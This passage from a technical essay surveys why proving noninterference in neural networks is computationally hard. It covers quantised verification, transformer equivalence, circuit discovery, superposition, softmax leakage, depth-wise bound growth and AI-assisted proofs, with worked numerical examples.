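Verification doesn't become easier in general just because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, deciding whether any permitted input can produce an output in a given region is NP-complete in both exact and rounded arithmetic. The network that encodes a formula in the proof uses only the constants 0, ½ and 1, which practically every number format can represent. Noninterference in rounded arithmetic stays in co-NP, because a counterexample is a pair of inputs that anyone can check by running the network twice.

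The problem becomes harder if the conditions refer to individual bits and the number format is specified as part of the problem. It is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One reason is that a short description can specify very long numbers, since a length of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write. For the usual linear conditions, however, Alsmann and colleagues conclude that verifiers could account for rounding without a fundamental increase in computation.

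The hardness results for transformers are stronger. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. This doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that for some idealised transformers, no algorithm can decide whether any input leads to a given result. With fixed-width arithmetic the question becomes decidable, but answering it may take a very large amount of computation.

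A deployed model accepts only a limited length of text, which removes some of this difficulty by making the number of possible inputs finite. There are still far too many to try, since 50,000 possible tokens give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

### Circuits are hard to find as well

We must find a circuit before we can prove that the components outside it have no influence. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed the task of finding circuits in MLPs, treating single neurons as the components. They distinguish circuits that must work on one given input from those that must work on all inputs. The next table shows some of their results. Σ₂ᵖ is the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

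| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most u neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can we remove any k or fewer neurons from a set H without changing the output? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Which circuit works, and which of its neurons can't it lose? | Quick | Open |

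The question about H deals with backup components, which matter only in combination. If H contains ten neurons, there are 1,024 sets to test on a given input, but if it contains 144 components, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, there are about 2 × 10⁴³. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the one-input question remains manageable as long as H is small.

Finding the smallest circuit is also hard for shallow networks. Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

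The last question in the table is easy because it only requires a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't lose. We can find one by removing neurons one after another until the output changes. The circuit we had just before the change still works and needs the neuron we removed next, though it may not need any of its others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the usual circuit searches, which also remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at this easier task. This could explain why they often return circuits that are too large or that fail on new inputs.

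*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that identifying input features that are redundant across all inputs is co-NP-complete for MLPs. Identifying features that are redundant for a given input is harder, one level up in the polynomial hierarchy, because many different sets of features might each be enough to explain a single prediction.

### What the theorems don't rule out

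These theorems concern methods that have to work for every network. The hard networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, and a trained network may be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results shouldn't stop efforts to interpret networks, although they see little evidence so far that trained networks are easy.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds a small random number to every weight and bias of a network. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial average running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This weakens the hope that hard networks need finely balanced weights that training would never produce.

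The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network with a single hidden layer, whose highest output is one-third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It uses formulas that are either fully satisfiable, which gives m/3, or always leave at least a tenth of the clauses false, which gives at most 0.3m. A limit halfway between these values is m/60 from each. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but it almost always stays below m/60. For 64 clauses, the chance that noise changes the answer is at most 0.03 percent.

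Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorem is also about limits on an output, so it is more relevant to approximate than to exact noninterference. Noise nearly always breaks an exact cancellation, and a single pair of runs will then probably reveal the influence.

The theorems also don't establish that verification takes exponential time. Until October 2026, researchers could have argued that it does from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI then refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that results derived from the hypothesis lose their support but aren't necessarily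 false. A faster 3-SAT algorithm also doesn't make every NP problem solvable in subexponential time, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Logic-gate networks translate well, since each gate needs only one variable. Two copies of a network with three layers of 300 gates give about 1,800 variables. But OpenAI's bound on the number of steps is roughly 2 to the power of

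n · log log n / √(log n)

If we take logarithms to base 2 and set the unknown constants to 1, this exponent is slightly larger than n for 1,800 variables, so the bound is no better than trying every combination. For a million variables, the exponent is about 970,000, only 3 percent less than n. Yet the general-purpose solvers that Kresse and colleagues used took only seconds on one of their largest networks. Worst-case bounds therefore poorly predict how long a particular proof will take.

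### Features that share the same space

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents by a direction in activation space. A network often represents more features than that space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when few features are active at once.

Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, in directions 120 degrees apart. It reads each feature by measuring how far the combined vector extends in that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading for the first is

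ReLU(a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃)

| Features active at strength 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the first feature is active, the ReLU removes all interference with the other readings. Also switching on the second feature halves the first reading, so noninterference between features holds only on a domain where at most one is active at a time.

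Larger spaces make the overlaps smaller but add more of them. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their combined effect on one feature's reading is usually about 10/64, or 0.16, because many of the overlaps cancel. If the overlaps all had the same sign, the effect would be 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the feature's own signal. A network can work well with the usual amount of interference, but a proof has to rule out the worst combination.

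Even if we limited the domain to realistic combinations of features, there would be too many to check separately. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 active features from 10,000. The mixing is also substantial in practice. In the story-writing model from *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the strongest feature normally supplied only 30 percent of a neuron's input. Weight-sparse transformers give each neuron fewer inputs, but they require much more compute.

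### Normalisation and softmax

In its simplest form, normalisation divides each vector by its length. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), while (3, 4, 12) has length 13 and becomes about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). Changing the third number changes the other two, although no weight connects them. Normalisation contributes to self-repair, which suggests that this effect matters in real language models.

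The effect is small when the source contributes little to the vector's length. If the rest of the vector has length 100 and the source adds a vector of length at most 1, the total length stays between 99 and 101, so the source can rescale the other contributions by only about 1 percent. To use this in a proof, a verifier needs a lower limit on the vector's length for every input in the domain. Normalisation acts on each position separately, so it doesn't undermine an attention mask that separates positions.

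Defining the output as the most probable token, rather than the probabilities, can remove some of the problem. If the final normalisation multiplies all scores by the same positive factor, the highest score stays the highest, so the most probable token doesn't change, although the probabilities do. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, and halving the scores changes these to 62 and 38 percent.

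Softmax poses a different problem because it never gives a weight of exactly 0 for finite scores. If an attention head scores a source 20 points below another position, the source's weight is at most e⁻²⁰, about 2 in a billion. That may be small enough for approximate noninterference. If all the values that the head averages lie between −10 and 10, and the gap never falls below 20, changing the source's content changes the result by less than 0.0000001.

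But many small weights can add up. A hundred thousand tokens, each with a gap of 20, can have a combined weight of about 0.0002. Keeping that total below one in a million would require a gap of just over 25. Trained attention is often much less selective. Gross and colleagues found a ratio of 3.4 between the weights of neighbouring numbers, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.2. A gap measured on ordinary text also isn't a proven limit, because an attacker may be able to reword the source.

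### Bounds that grow with depth

A simple way to limit an influence is to bound how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two runs. If a transformer layer's own result changes by at most half the difference in its input, adding it to the residual stream can enlarge the difference by a factor of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. After 32 such layers the bound is

1.5³² ≈ 430,000

This proof then guarantees only that a difference of 0.001 at the start grows to at most 430 at the end. To guarantee a final difference below 0.1, the starting difference would have to be below about 0.0000002.

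The real difference is usually much smaller, because a layer doesn't enlarge all differences equally. Suppose one layer doubles one number and halves another, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the combined bound is 4, but together they leave both numbers unchanged. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers may also counteract a disturbance. A bound that treats each layer separately doesn't account for either effect.

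Analysing several layers together would capture some of this, but it would bring back the many combinations of ReLU states. Ladner and Althoff's direct searches on GPT-2 also found larger errors in later layers, so weak bounds don't explain all of the growth.

### Choosing what to call a component

A proof about a component also depends on how we divide the network into units. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that circuit researchers have to choose their smallest units in advance, and usually assume each unit performs a single operation. Different analyses can then find different circuits for the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues use neurons as their units, but a learned feature need not correspond to a single neuron.

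Suppose two neurons have activations n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b, and the output is n₁ + n₂ = 2a. The feature b has no influence on the output. But patching either neuron alone from a run with a different b changes the output, so we can't rule out either one. We can still rule out a direction in their activation space, because raising n₁ and lowering n₂ by the same amount, however large, provably has no effect.

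Linear algebra can find directions that have no effect on a small part of a transformer. Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and an attention head reads it through three matrices that each produce 128 numbers. The head can respond to at most 384 independent directions, so at least 3,712 cannot affect it. This proof is exact, but it covers only one head and starts after the normalisation step. It rarely extends to the whole model, because other heads respond to different directions and an MLP often has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

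A learned feature dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, can help find useful directions, but it leaves an error, the part of the activation that its features don't reconstruct. A proof that covers only the features misses any influence that passes through the error. For example, if an activation is 10a + b and the dictionary contains only a feature for a, the features omit b, but later layers still receive it.

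A dictionary can seem accurate and still leave a large error. If it explains 90 percent of the variance, the error is about 32 percent as large as an activation's typical distance from the mean, because √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The error bounds that Ladner and Althoff proved for GPT-2 were also too large to be of much use. A full proof has to treat the error as another source of influence and hold even when the error takes its most harmful value.

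### Tolerances, smaller domains and easier networks

Allowing a small change in the output can make some of these obstacles manageable. With a score gap of 20, changing a source moves an attention head's result by less than 0.0000001. If later layers enlarge this by a factor of at most 430,000, the final change is below about 0.04, which may be acceptable. With a gap of 10, the same calculation gives a bound of nearly 800, which is too large for the proof to be useful. A realistic model has many heads that could each pass on some influence, so the limits would have to be tighter still.

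Restricting the domain also helps because it fixes the state of more ReLUs, but the proof then applies only to the restricted domain. In Fukuda and colleagues' experiment, letting fewer inputs vary cut the average number of uncertain ReLUs from 406 to 17. Seventeen ReLUs have at most 131,072 combinations of states, compared with about 10¹²² for 406.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. If training reduced each layer's own sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.05, the bound for 32 layers would fall from 430,000 to 1.05³², or about 4.8. In Serra and colleagues' small digit classifiers, a mild penalty on large weights during training produced provably inactive neurons without reducing accuracy.

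Wurm considers it reasonable to avoid the hard check by building in properties that a design can guarantee. For example, if a network is monotone by construction, no one needs a solver to show that raising a risk factor never lowers the risk score. Attention masks can similarly guarantee noninterference, but this only works when the model can perform its task without the blocked information.

### Proofs written by machines

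AI systems could do much of the proof design that Gross and colleagues did by hand. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm came from a Claude model, and the published text is mostly AI-generated. According to its page on the preprint site, humans understand some parts of it. The proof is also written in Lean, so a computer can check every step and the result doesn't depend on human understanding. Wurm used Claude to propose definitions and draft arguments for the theorems about noninterference, then checked them all personally.

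An AI system may be able to find a proof for one particular network even though the problem is hard in the worst case. It can look for an explanation specific to that network, and a checker only has to confirm that the steps are valid for the network's weights.

Unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt, every proof format that a computer can check quickly leaves some true claims of noninterference without a short proof, and better AI would not change that. Nobody knows whether claims about typical trained networks are among them. When a network ignores a secret because two large terms always cancel, a proof can use that fact. But if thousands of unrelated small effects happen to stay below the tolerance, a prover may have to bound them all together over the whole domain.
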